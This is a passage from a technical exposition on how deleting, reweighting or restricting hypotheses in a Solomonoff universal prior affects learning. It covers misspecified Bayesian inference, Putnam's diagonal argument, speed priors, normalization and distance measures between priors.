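Someone who wants the mixture to stop learning μ might go through the list and delete every hypothesis that dominates μ. This can still fail, because hypotheses that do not dominate μ singly may do so together. Let μ₁ predict zeros for ever, let μ₂ predict ones for ever, and let μ = ½μ₁ + ½μ₂. Neither μ₁ nor μ₂ dominates μ, since each gives probability zero to strings that μ allows. So both stay on the list, with weights w₁ and w₂, and

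w₁·μ₁(x) + w₂·μ₂(x) ≥ 2 × (the smaller of w₁ and w₂) × μ(x).

Combining the parts of μ in the mixture gives μ again. The fair coin can be split in the same way, into a coin whose first toss always gives 0 and another whose first toss always gives 1.

A hypothesis μ that predicts one fixed sequence with certainty cannot be split like this, and deleting every hypothesis that dominates it does end the mixture's dominance. Each remaining hypothesis gives the first n bits of the sequence a probability that shrinks to zero as n grows. Finitely many hypotheses hold all but an arbitrarily small part of the total weight, so the mixture's probability for those n bits also shrinks to zero.

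Even then, the mixture may still learn. Under Laplace's rule, a method for estimating the bias of a coin, the chance of another zero after n zeros is (n+1)/(n+2). The rule gives a run of n zeros a total probability of 1/(n+1), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so it does not dominate Z and would not be deleted. But its predictions converge to certainty that the next bit is zero. It loses about 10 bits over the first thousand zeros and only about 10 more by the millionth. A mixture that contains Laplace's rule loses at most a constant number of bits more than the rule itself.

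So dominance is a stronger condition than learning requires. Leike gives the example of a source that produces a 1 with probability 2/3 at each step until the first 0, and behaves like a fair coin afterwards. The fair-coin hypothesis does not dominate this source, because the probability it assigns to a run of n ones is smaller by a factor of (4/3)^n, which grows without bound. But the first 0 arrives with probability 1, and from then on the two make the same predictions.

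Leike's thesis also collects theorems on when learning is possible in a very strong sense, where the predictor's probabilities for every event converge to the true probabilities. These events include those that depend on the whole infinite sequence, such as whether it contains infinitely many ones. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that this convergence happens with probability 1 if every event with positive probability under the source also has positive probability under the predictor. Kalai and Lehrer proved a converse in 1994, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a predictor that gives positive probability to every finite string the source can produce. The condition applies to the mixture as a whole, so checking the hypotheses one at a time cannot settle whether a deletion has worked.

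### How much a universal prior can lose

In August 2026 Young proved that a universal prior can remain universal after losing nearly everything one would ordinarily call a hypothesis. The theorem came out of work on learning from a collection of separate sequences, for which Young used a mixture whose hypotheses are themselves universal priors. This raised the question of whether such a mixture loses anything by leaving out hypotheses that are not universal priors.

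A prior can be made from a list of lower semicomputable semimeasures by giving each entry a positive weight and summing the weighted entries. The weights must be lower semicomputable and add up to at most one. If every universal prior is on the list, then by Young's theorem the priors made this way are exactly the universal priors. The list may leave out every other hypothesis, including the fair coin and the digits of π.

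One half of the proof shows that any mixture c over the shortened list is a universal prior. Some universal prior ξ is on the list with positive weight, and multiplying out its term gives every hypothesis, including the deleted ones, a positive weight in c. This half uses only one universal prior, so c would still be universal if the deletion left just one universal prior on the list.

The other half starts with an arbitrary universal prior ξ and rewrites it as a mixture over the shortened list. Since c is lower semicomputable, it is one of the hypotheses in ξ, and its weight there is more than some small rational number δ. Take δ of that weight away and rescale:

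ξ′ = (ξ − δ·c) / (1 − δ).

Every weight in ξ′ is still positive, so ξ′ is a universal prior and appears on the shortened list. Rearranging gives

ξ = (1 − δ)·ξ′ + δ·c.

Here ξ′ is an entry on the list and c is a mixture of all the entries, so ξ is also a mixture over the list, with every weight positive.

If δ is one in a thousand, this puts at least 99.9% of the weight on a single entry, ξ′, which is almost a copy of ξ. The theorem is correct, but its result is this strong because it defines "hypothesis" broadly enough to include universal priors, and the ones that remain still contain all the deleted hypotheses.

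Young's theorem compares two sets of priors, so deleting a hypothesis can still change a particular prior. For example, the lopsided prior described earlier gave 7/8 of its weight to the digits of π. Deleting π from its list and rescaling produces another universal prior, but the new prior gives π only a small initial probability, which comes from other hypotheses. It may need tens or hundreds of bits of data to raise that probability to about where the old prior started.

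The proof is also non-constructive. It shows that weights that would undo a deletion exist, but gives no general method for finding them. Young points out that ξ′ and c must each have a position on the relevant list, but there may be no way to find it. One obstacle is that no procedure can decide whether a given machine is universal. People can list the machines they can prove universal, but such a list is never complete.

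### Why a program cannot delete by meaning

Blocking one code word is easy, since the machine can be set not to run it. Deleting a distribution means finding every program that generates it, and no procedure can do this in general. For any program q, we can write a new program that copies coin flips to its output while running q in the background, and prints only zeros once q halts. The new program generates a fair coin if and only if q never halts. A procedure that identified every program for the fair coin would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

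This does not always stop the edited prior from being lower semicomputable. To approximate the prior from below, a procedure only has to recognize the hypotheses that stay, with no time limit for each one. Suppose μ is a computable probability measure. The procedure starts with every weight at zero and restores a hypothesis's weight when it finds a string to which that hypothesis gives more probability than μ does. It never restores μ. It does restore every other computable probability measure, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one, so a measure that differs from μ must exceed it on some string. It also restores every universal prior, because if one never exceeded μ, then μ would be a computable measure that dominates every hypothesis, and no such measure exists. The only other hypotheses that stay deleted are semimeasures that never exceed μ. The edited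 prior is lower semicomputable, and by Young's theorem it is universal.

Deleting hypotheses can make the prior harder to compute when the deletion depends on a property that no finite amount of output can confirm. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined the effect of deleting the contribution of every program that prints only finitely many bits. This deletion does not harm learning, because hypotheses that are true probability measures lose nothing, and the edited prior dominates all of them with the same constants as before. But for some universal machines, the edited prior is no longer lower semicomputable, or even computable in the limit.

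The proof uses a machine whose programs encode a hard question, such as whether program number n halts on every input. For each n, a program p_n prints n+1 ones and a zero, then runs program number n on one input after another, printing another zero each time a run finishes. So p_n prints for ever if program number n halts on every input, and otherwise it stalls. The code word for p_n has n+2 bits, so p_n adds 2^(−n−2) to the edited probability of its opening string if it prints for ever, and nothing if it stalls.

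The rest of the machine treats every string the same as its mirror image, which is the string with 0s and 1s exchanged. We can therefore answer the question about program number n by comparing the edited probabilities of the opening string and its mirror image. No procedure can answer that question for every n, even if it is allowed to change its answer any finite number of times, so no such procedure can compute the edited prior.

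Some restrictions are much easier to enforce, such as the requirement that probabilities sum to at most one. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) enforces this one while listing all the lower semicomputable semimeasures on a countable set. The method runs every program that prints rising estimates of probabilities, and ignores any new estimate that would push the total above one. Programs that keep to the limit are unaffected, and the others lose only the excess. This works because a program that breaks the limit does so after a finite number of steps. Stalling can't be detected this way, because a program that has stalled looks the same as one that is about to print its next bit.

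An edit that stops the mixture from learning μ must also remove the universal priors, and no procedure can identify them all. It is much simpler to start with a short, fixed list of hypotheses. Statisticians routinely do this, so they have had to work out what happens when the true hypothesis is not on the list.

### What a Bayesian learns without the true hypothesis

A statistical model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses matches the source of the data. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) points out that in models with finitely many parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a misspecified model. Similarly, the effect of reweighting hypotheses fades with more data, but more data generally do not make up for a deletion that truly removes a hypothesis.

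After such a deletion, the regret bound still holds against the hypotheses that remain, but only against those. When the data are independent draws from one source, the best remaining hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source. This divergence is the hypothesis's expected extra log loss per observation, compared with predicting from the true probabilities. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.7, and the only remaining hypotheses assign that outcome probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Their divergences are 0.119 and 0.041 bits per toss, respectively. After 1,000 tosses, the evidence typically favours 0.8 by about 78 bits, and the forecast stays at 0.8 from then on. The mixture therefore continues to incur about 41 bits more log loss per thousand tosses than a forecaster who knows the true probability.

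Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave an early general proof that, under certain conditions, the posterior weight ends up within a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, where the prior puts its weight, and the actual source. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove for a broad class of models that the posterior weight gathers near the remaining hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

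Berk showed that the set can contain several hypotheses, and that the weights need not settle within it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple case. A coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses say that it lands 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Both are equally wrong. Each 1 adds 2 bits of evidence for 0.8, and each 0 takes 2 bits away. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of ones and zeros typically differ by about 100, which gives about 200 bits of evidence for one of the hypotheses. The Bayesian is then practically certain of it. But the lead follows a random walk, so it will return to zero and change sides repeatedly.

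Learning can also be slow when one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other. If the coin lands 1 with probability 0.6, the hypothesis 0.8 is closer than 0.2, but after 50 tosses it still has about a one in ten chance of not being ahead. If the true probability were 0.8, that chance would be less than 1 in 10,000.

None of this applies if every remaining hypothesis has infinite divergence from the source. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) notes that the usual convergence theorems fail in that case. Deleting both F and S from the toy mixture has this effect, because the remaining hypotheses, Z and A, both give probability zero to ten zeros followed by a 1. When the 1 arrives, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the next forecast is undefined.

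The mixture can predict badly for a long time even when a good hypothesis is still on the list. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed this with ordinary linear regression, and the 2014 version of their study reports the experiments in more detail. The task was to predict a number Y from 50 or 100 other numbers, of which only the first four mattered. Each hypothesis used the first p numbers and assumed that the noise in Y was equally strong everywhere. The prior favoured small values of p.

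In one set of experiments that assumption was true, and the noise had a variance of 1/40. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each data point had noise. Half the time there was none, and Y and all the other numbers were exactly zero. The rest of the time the noise had a variance of 1/20, so the average variance was still 1/40. The best available hypothesis was the same in both cases, and used four numbers with the right coefficients.

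Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. With the correct noise assumption, the Bayesian mixture predicted very well, whether it had 50 numbers to choose from or 100. With the wrong assumption, it put its weight on hypotheses that used far too many numbers. Over the first 100 data points, with 50 numbers available, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It also underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 numbers than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover if there were no limit on how many numbers were available. They have not proved this for regression, although Grünwald and Langford proved a similar result in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

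The noise-free points caused the failure, even though they look like the easiest data to predict. By combining many overcomplicated hypotheses, the mixture could predict a very small spread at those points. This improved its log loss by more than it lost on the noisy points, where its central predictions were off. In one run, after about 90 data points, the mixture was so far ahead of the best single hypothesis that such a lead had a probability below e^(−30), about one in ten trillion, under the mixture's own prior. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The guarantee on log loss held throughout, but it did not carry over to squared error, because the mixture behaved unlike any hypothesis in it.

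A full universal prior cannot show hypercompression, because it is one of its own hypotheses and so cannot outperform all of them. Deleting the universal priors and the other mixtures from its hypotheses removes this guarantee.

As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen propose letting the data change the weights more slowly. Before each update, their method takes the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the data and raises it to a power between 0 and 1. This power, called the learning rate, is chosen by checking past predictions, and in one example the chosen rate was about 0.4. The method predicted far better than the standard rule when the noise assumption was wrong, and in the main experiments it was only slightly worse when the assumption was right.

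A learning rate can keep weight off bad hypotheses early on, but it cannot add a missing one. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) reports that, as the data grow, the forecasts for learning rates within fixed bounds converge to those of the best-fitting hypothesis in the model, so the choice of rate eventually makes no difference.

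## Restricting the prior to a smaller class of hypotheses

Some edits keep one family of hypotheses and drop the rest. The family might contain only true probability measures, only hypotheses that a computer can run quickly, or only hypotheses under which the data never stop. The resulting priors are not universal, so no reweighting can produce them, and none can do everything the original could.

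### Computable measures only

Solomonoff's 1964 paper already included a mixture over all computable probability measures:

ξ_comp(x) = the sum over all computable measures μ of w(μ) × μ(x),

with every weight above zero. This mixture dominates each computable measure, so the regret bound and the convergence theorem hold for all of them. If the weights add up to one, it is also a true measure, with no missing probability. Sterkenburg finds its assumption, that a computable measure generates the data, more natural than the assumption that a lower semicomputable semimeasure does.

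The restricted mixture can no longer keep up with the universal prior on every sequence. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) study a version whose weights shrink quickly, and construct a sequence on which it falls steadily behind. After n bits, its total log loss exceeds that of the universal prior by at least √n − log₂ n bits, up to a constant, or about 980 bits when n is one million. The sequence is not typical of any computable measure, so this loss matters only if one expects data without a computable source.

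The restricted mixture is also harder to compute, because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that no program can compute their version even in the limit, although it has fewer hypotheses than the universal prior.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No choice of weights makes ξ_comp computable. This follows from an argument Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was trying to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no predictor meets both conditions.

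Suppose a computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. We can use it to build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we compute its probabilities for the next bit and write down the less likely bit, or a 0 if the two are equally likely. A program can carry out this procedure because the predictor is computable, so the sequence is computable too. But the predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so it does not converge on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption. Its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a program that prints the sequence has zero loss.

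A program that can only approximate the predictor's probabilities cannot always determine whether two of them are exactly equal. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, solves this by allowing a small error ε. The predictor then assigns the actual next bit a probability of at most 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.1, it still loses at least about 0.74 bits per step.

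Laplace's rule is a simple example. After a zeros and b ones, it gives another zero a probability of (a+1)/(a+b+2). It first gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so the diagonal sequence starts with a 0. The rule then gives a second 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next bit is a 1. The probabilities are then equal again, and the sequence continues 010101… After 100 bits, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of about 103 bits, three more than a predictor that gives each bit a probability of 1/2. Mixing the alternating sequence into the predictor would fix this failure, but the new predictor would also be computable and would have a diagonal sequence of its own.

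### Semimeasures escape only in part

Computability theory has a similar argument about functions. No program can list every computable function that is defined on all inputs. If one listed them as f₁, f₂ and so on, then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined on all inputs, but it would differ from every function on the list. The argument fails if the list includes functions that are undefined on some inputs, because f_n(n) may have no value. Sterkenburg presents the use of semimeasures as the equivalent step for probabilities, since the universal prior is one of its own hypotheses.

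Hutter worked out which kinds of prior can dominate which classes of hypotheses.

| Kind of prior | Can it dominate every computable measure? | Every lower semicomputable semimeasure? | Every measure computable in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable measure or semimeasure | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure computable in the limit | Yes | Yes | No |

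The last column comes from applying Putnam's diagonal argument to programs with an oracle for the halting problem. The argument still works for these programs, and the measures they can compute are the ones computable in the limit.

However, Sterkenburg proves with another diagonal argument that no program can approximate the universal prior's forecasts from below. The original construction is not enough, because an estimate that only rises can show that a probability is above 1/2 but never that it is below. A program therefore cannot pick out the less likely bit, but it can wait until the estimates show which bit is more likely.

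Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. The sequence of all ones is computable, so the universal prior converges on it, and the probability of another 1 must eventually exceed 1/2. The program searches for a number t₀ of ones after which this holds, then writes t₀ ones and a 0. Continuing from there with ones for ever would also give a computable sequence, so the program can find a t₁ such that the probability of a 1 is again above 1/2 after t₁ more ones. It writes those ones and another 0, then repeats the process. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each written when the probability of a 1 is above 1/2. The universal prior converges on every computable sequence but cannot converge on this one, so the supposed program does not exist. Leike and Hutter had proved the same fact less directly in 2015.

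Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, which follows if a method must be as computable as the predictors it competes with. If bounded regret against every computable predictor is enough, the universal prior and ξ_comp both achieve it, but neither is computable.

### Speed priors

A learner with limited time might keep only the hypotheses that a computer can run quickly, for example by fixing a time limit in advance. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a 1989 method of this kind by the mathematician Vladimir Vovk. It runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. But it is only guaranteed to learn sources that stay within the chosen limit, and it fails for many sources that need more time.

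The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior in 2002 that needs no fixed limit. His speed prior uses a search that runs in phases. In phase i, the search gives every program p of at most i bits 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. The prior is

S_Fast(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that print x in phase i).

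Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this equals

the sum of 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p,x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p,x) is the number of steps p needs to print x. A program's length counts twice, because a longer program gets less weight within a phase and also finishes in a later phase. They propose a variant in which length counts once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p,x) over all programs p that print x.

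A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps to print x adds 2^(−20) to M(x), 2^(−30) to S_Kt(x) and about 2^(−50) to S_Fast(x). Under S_Kt, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. (Other proposals penalize memory instead of time.)

The running time in the denominator grows with the data, so the usual proof of dominance fails and the bound on regret grows too, though slowly for easy sequences. For example, if a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, S_Kt gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n². Its total log loss is then at most 100 + 2·log₂ n bits, or about 140 after a million bits of data, which also limits its mistakes to about 140.

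Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for chance processes. Suppose a program can compute the probabilities of the source μ in polynomial time, at least to within a constant factor. Let E be the expected number of mistakes in n steps by a predictor that knows μ. Then the predictor based on S_Kt makes at most

2D_n + 2√(E·D_n)

more, where D_n grows no faster than log n. Hutter's bound for Bayesian mixtures has the same form, but with a constant in place of D_n.

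The proof uses an interval-cutting sampler like the earlier one for a biased coin. Some string of at most −log₂ μ(x) + 2 flips, up to a constant, makes the sampler print x in a number of steps polynomial in n and −log μ(x). S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n and −log μ(x).

For S_Fast the argument gives only μ(x)² in place of μ(x), because program length counts twice. If the source is a fair coin, the bound allows n extra bits of loss over n steps, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast predicts chance processes less well, but they have not proved it.

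Both speed priors are computable, so by Putnam's argument each has a computable diagonal sequence that it can never learn. The same argument limits how fast they can be computed. If a program could compute S_Kt in polynomial time, it could also print the diagonal sequence in polynomial time. S_Kt would then get every bit of that sequence wrong, but by the theorem it can make only about log n mistakes on such sequences.

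To estimate S_Fast(x), a program can run the first k phases of the search and ignore the rest, which contribute at most 2^(−k). S_Fast(x) is never much smaller than 2^(−2n), so slightly more than 2n phases are enough. The work roughly doubles with each phase, so the total is exponential in n. For S_Kt, the bound on the ignored part is about 2/k, because a huge number of long programs might finish quickly. This requires more than 2^n phases, so the total work is doubly exponential in n.

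| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Of order log n at most | Of order log n at most |
| Extra mistakes on a polynomial-time chance process | No useful bound known | Of order √(n·log n) at most |
| Time that suffices to compute it for any string of n bits | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time that suffices on a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

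### Neth's dilemma

Any version of the universal prior that a person or machine could run is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two defences of Solomonoff's method therefore conflict. One appeals to convergence to answer the charge that the method is arbitrary, and the other appeals to approximation to answer the charge that it is incomputable.

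The first defence depends on dominance. Two universal priors dominate each other, so once both are true measures, they assign probability zero to the same events. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then implies that, with probability 1 under either prior, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

Two approximations can differ in which events they give positive probability. Neth assumes that the approximation p someone uses to make decisions is a computable probability measure, so p gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence. A second approximation p′ may give that sequence a positive probability. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that p′ must then give a positive probability to polarization, where the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p′ assign to the same event converges to 1 as both are updated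 on the same data.

For example, suppose p treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and p′ divides its weight equally between that hypothesis and the hypothesis that all bits are zeros. After ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is a zero is 0.9995 under p′ and 1/2 under p. The probability that every later bit is also a zero is about 0.999 under p′ and 0 under p. These are crude approximations, but Sterkenburg's earlier point about time limits implies that any computable predictor can count as an approximation.

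A defender of Solomonoff's prior must therefore either accept a prior that nobody can use or rely on approximations, which lose the convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless. The choice of approximation method is also arbitrary, like the choice of machine.

Neth considers two replies. The first is to allow only approximations that agree about which events are possible. But each approximation gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, so all the others would have to give it probability zero too. They would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions. The second reply is that the approximations are only tools for estimating one's real probabilities, which are those of the universal prior. Neth grants that this would work for someone who had an incomputable prior, but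 doubts that any physical person or machine could have one.

The dilemma is sound, but it removes only the guarantee that different approximations will eventually agree. Two approximations risk lasting disagreement only if at least one does not dominate the source of the data, because any approximation that does will converge to the source's probabilities with probability 1. Neth accepts that the argument is no problem for Bayesians who regard every prior as a personal starting point.

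### Removing the probability of stopping

The probability missing from the universal prior behaves like a chance that the data stop. Neth notes that Bayesians have a reason to object to this, because someone whose probabilities break the usual rules can end up accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose. Solomonoff's remedy, called normalization, rescales the two forecasts at every step:

M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) × M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where b is 0 or 1,

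starting from a probability of 1 for the empty string. If M gives a 0 a probability of 0.6 and a 1 a probability of 0.3, the normalized forecasts are 2/3 and 1/3. The ratio between them stays the same.

Since M(x0) + M(x1) is never more than M(x), the rescaling never lowers a probability. So M_norm(x) ≥ M(x) for every string x, which means M_norm dominates everything M dominates and has regret bounds at least as good. The only thing M_norm cannot learn is that the data will end, which for an agent might mean its own death.

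The normalized prior cannot be approximated from below, and no other normalization formula could avoid this. If a program could approximate a true measure from below, it could also approximate it from above. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so subtracting the rising estimates for all the other strings from 1 would give a falling estimate for the remaining one. The measure would then be computable, but no computable measure dominates every computable measure. A prior that does dominate them all therefore cannot be both a true measure and approximable from below.

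Leike and Hutter show that M_norm is computable in the limit. M's forecasts are also only computable in the limit, so using M_norm for forecasting loses no computability. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts such a measure should not prefer a mixture of all measures that are computable in the limit. One reason, based on Hutter's table, is that this mixture would dominate all of them and so could not itself be computable in the limit.

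Deleting the programs that stall leaves only programs that print forever, so rescaling once at the start is enough, although the result can be harder to compute, as described earlier. Normalization instead keeps the stalling programs in the mixture and shares out the missing probability as it appears, in proportion to the current forecasts.

### A narrower class that predicts every random sequence

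Restricting the class can also remove some of the exceptional sequences on which the forecasts fail to converge. In Per Martin-Löf's sense, an individual sequence is random for μ if there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c·μ(x) for every opening string x of the sequence. The log-probability that the universal prior M assigns to x then never exceeds μ's by more than a fixed number of bits. For a fair coin, this means that no program can compress the opening strings by more than a fixed number of bits. If μ is computable, a sequence drawn from it is random for μ with probability 1.

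Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal prior that fails to converge on one such sequence. This showed an error in a well-known textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which had included a proof that the universal prior converges on all of them.

They start with any universal prior M and build a sequence α that is random for a fair coin. The nth bit of α is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. If the bit is 1, the string still has a probability of at most 2^(−n), because the string before it had at most 2^(−n+1) and adding a 0 would have used more than 2^(−n) of that. So M never gives the first n bits of α a higher probability than the coin does. If all sequences are ordered from 000… on the left to 111… on the right, α is the leftmost one with this property. No program can compute α, but as a program's estimates of M rise, its approximation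 of α moves only to the right.

Now let ν(x) be the probability that a series of fair coin flips begins with x and lies to the left of α. As the guess at α moves right, the estimate of ν(x) rises, so ν is lower semicomputable. Wherever α has a 0, a 1 would lead to the right of α, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1. If the next bit of α is a 1, ν gives the string through that 0 at least half the probability the coin does.

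Mixing 8/9 of ν with 1/9 of M gives a universal prior, by the mixing lemma. But at every 01 in α, this prior gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, when the true probability is 1/2. A random sequence has 01 at about a quarter of its positions, so the forecasts never converge to 1/2. The prior's total log loss still stays within a constant of the fair coin's, because its higher loss on other bits offsets its lower loss on these zeros.

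Hutter and Muchnik give a second proof, which adds an arbitrarily small share of another hypothesis to the prior. Either the original prior or the altered one fails on α, but the proof does not identify which. In 2007 they left open whether every universal prior fails on some random sequence.

The hypothesis ν leaves out everything to the right of α, so its total probability is below one and it is not a true measure. Hutter and Muchnik therefore build a mixture in which hypotheses like this eventually stop contributing. They use the quasimeasures, a class that a program can list and that is slightly wider than the class of computable measures. A quasimeasure is either a true measure or a function that, for some n, behaves like a measure on strings of up to n bits, has a total probability above 1 − 1/n, and gives zero to all longer strings.

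A program can cut any lower semicomputable semimeasure down to a quasimeasure. It adds up the rising estimates of the probabilities of all n-bit strings. When the total exceeds 1 − 1/n, the program accepts the hypothesis for strings of up to n bits and tries a larger n. A true measure passes every test and stays unchanged. If ν has a total of 0.6, it passes at n = 2, where the threshold is 0.5, but fails at n = 3, where the threshold is about 0.67, so it drops out of the mixture after two bits of data. Every universal prior also drops out at some length, because part of its probability is missing from the start, so the program doesn't need to identify which hypotheses are universal to remove them.

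The new mixture, W, gives the ith quasimeasure on the list a weight of i^(−6)·2^(−i). W is lower semicomputable and dominates every computable measure. Hutter and Muchnik prove that if a sequence is random for a computable measure μ, W's forecasts on that sequence converge to μ's.

The proof first shows that the quasimeasures that are not true measures reach zero one after another as the data grow, so W approaches the mixture over the computable measures alone. It then adds the measures one at a time to show that this mixture converges to μ. It takes k bits to specify which of the first k hypotheses are true measures, and given those bits, a program can compute the mixture of those measures. A bound on the expected error can therefore be turned into a bound for each random sequence. The weights shrink so fast that all the later additions together change the forecasts by only a limited amount.

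W does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so on some strings its loss exceeds the universal prior's by arbitrarily many bits. Its small weights also make the regret bounds worse. For the 1,000th hypothesis on the list, the bound is about 1,060 bits, compared with about 20 bits plus a constant under the simplicity weights. W's benefit is limited to sequences that have a total probability of zero under the true source, so a forecaster would have little practical reason to use it. But the result proves that adding hypotheses to a mixture can take away a kind of convergence that the smaller mixture had.

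A narrower class can also make convergence worse. Hutter studied mixtures over coins with different biases, using a version of Martin-Löf's definition of randomness with the mixture in place of M. If the biases include every fraction between 0 and 1, the mixture converges on every sequence that is random in this sense. If there is a gap between two neighbouring biases, it can fail to converge. Suppose one coin lands 1 with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, both have equal weight, and the data are 010101… Each pair of bits has probability 3/16 under both coins, so their weights are equal again after every pair. The mixture's probability of a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 for ever. The sequence still counts as random for both coins under this definition, because neither hypothesis in the mixture predicts the alternation.

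## Measuring how far an edited prior is from the original

Two edits can remove almost the same amount of weight from a prior and have very different effects on learning. Dividing a hypothesis's weight by a thousand adds at most about 10 bits to a learner's total log loss, whereas deleting the hypothesis can add any number of bits. Four measures of the distance between an edited prior ξ′ and the original ξ are in common use, and an edit that is small by one measure can be large by another.

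Most of these measures apply to true probability measures, but the universal prior is a semimeasure. Leike notes that every semimeasure corresponds to a true measure over finite and infinite sequences together, in which the missing probability belongs to the finite ones. In effect, "the data stop here" becomes a possible outcome. If the weights also add up to one, everything below applies to universal priors. (Solomonoff's normalization also gives a true measure, but because it rescales at every step, the simple formula for a deletion would no longer hold exactly.)

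### Four measures

Dominance in both directions means that there are constants c and c′ above zero such that, for every string x,

ξ′(x) ≥ c·ξ(x) and ξ(x) ≥ c′·ξ′(x).

The edit adds at most −log c bits to the total log loss and saves at most −log c′ bits, whatever the data.

Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the worst case with an average. For two measures P and Q, the divergence over n bits is

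D_n(P‖Q) = the sum over all strings x of n bits of P(x) × log( P(x)/Q(x) ),

and D(P‖Q) is its limit as n grows. This is the total extra log loss that someone who believes P expects from predicting with Q. The order matters, because P supplies the average. If P allows a string that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite, by the convention set out in *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026), among other places.

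Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The event may depend on the whole infinite sequence. The distance lies between 0 and 1.

Q merges with P, in the sense of merging of opinions, if the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero as data arrive, with probability 1 under P. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees this if Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P.

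QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves the theorem by tracking the ratio P(x)/Q(x) as the data x grow. Under the condition, the ratio converges to a finite, positive limit with P-probability 1. The distance between the two forecasts of the future is half the size of the ratio's remaining relative change, averaged under Q, so it shrinks as the ratio settles.

Merging can be slow. In the lecture's example, two people watch the same coin. Both hold smooth priors over its bias, but at first one expects a 1 with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89. In 80 simulated sequences, with each bias drawn from the first person's prior, the average distance between their forecasts of the whole future fell from 0.99 to 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. By then, their forecasts for the next flip differed by less than 0.004.

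Agreement about the next bit is therefore much weaker than merging. If the coin's bias is exactly 0.65, neither person's prior merges with the truth, because a smooth prior gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. The distance stays at 1 even though the forecasts for the next flip converge to 0.65. A universal prior does merge with the truth here, because the coin is one of its hypotheses.

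### How the measures are related

Dominance is the strongest of the four. If Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every x, then log(P(x)/Q(x)) is at most −log c for every x, so its average under P, which is D(P‖Q), is also at most −log c.

The converse is false. The source described earlier produces a 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 and then behaves like a fair coin. The fair-coin hypothesis does not dominate this source, but the source's divergence from the fair coin is only about 0.25 bits. Each step up to and including the first 0 contributes 0.082 bits, and there are three such steps on average.

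A small divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, with the divergence measured in nats. A divergence of 0.01 bits limits the distance to 0.06.

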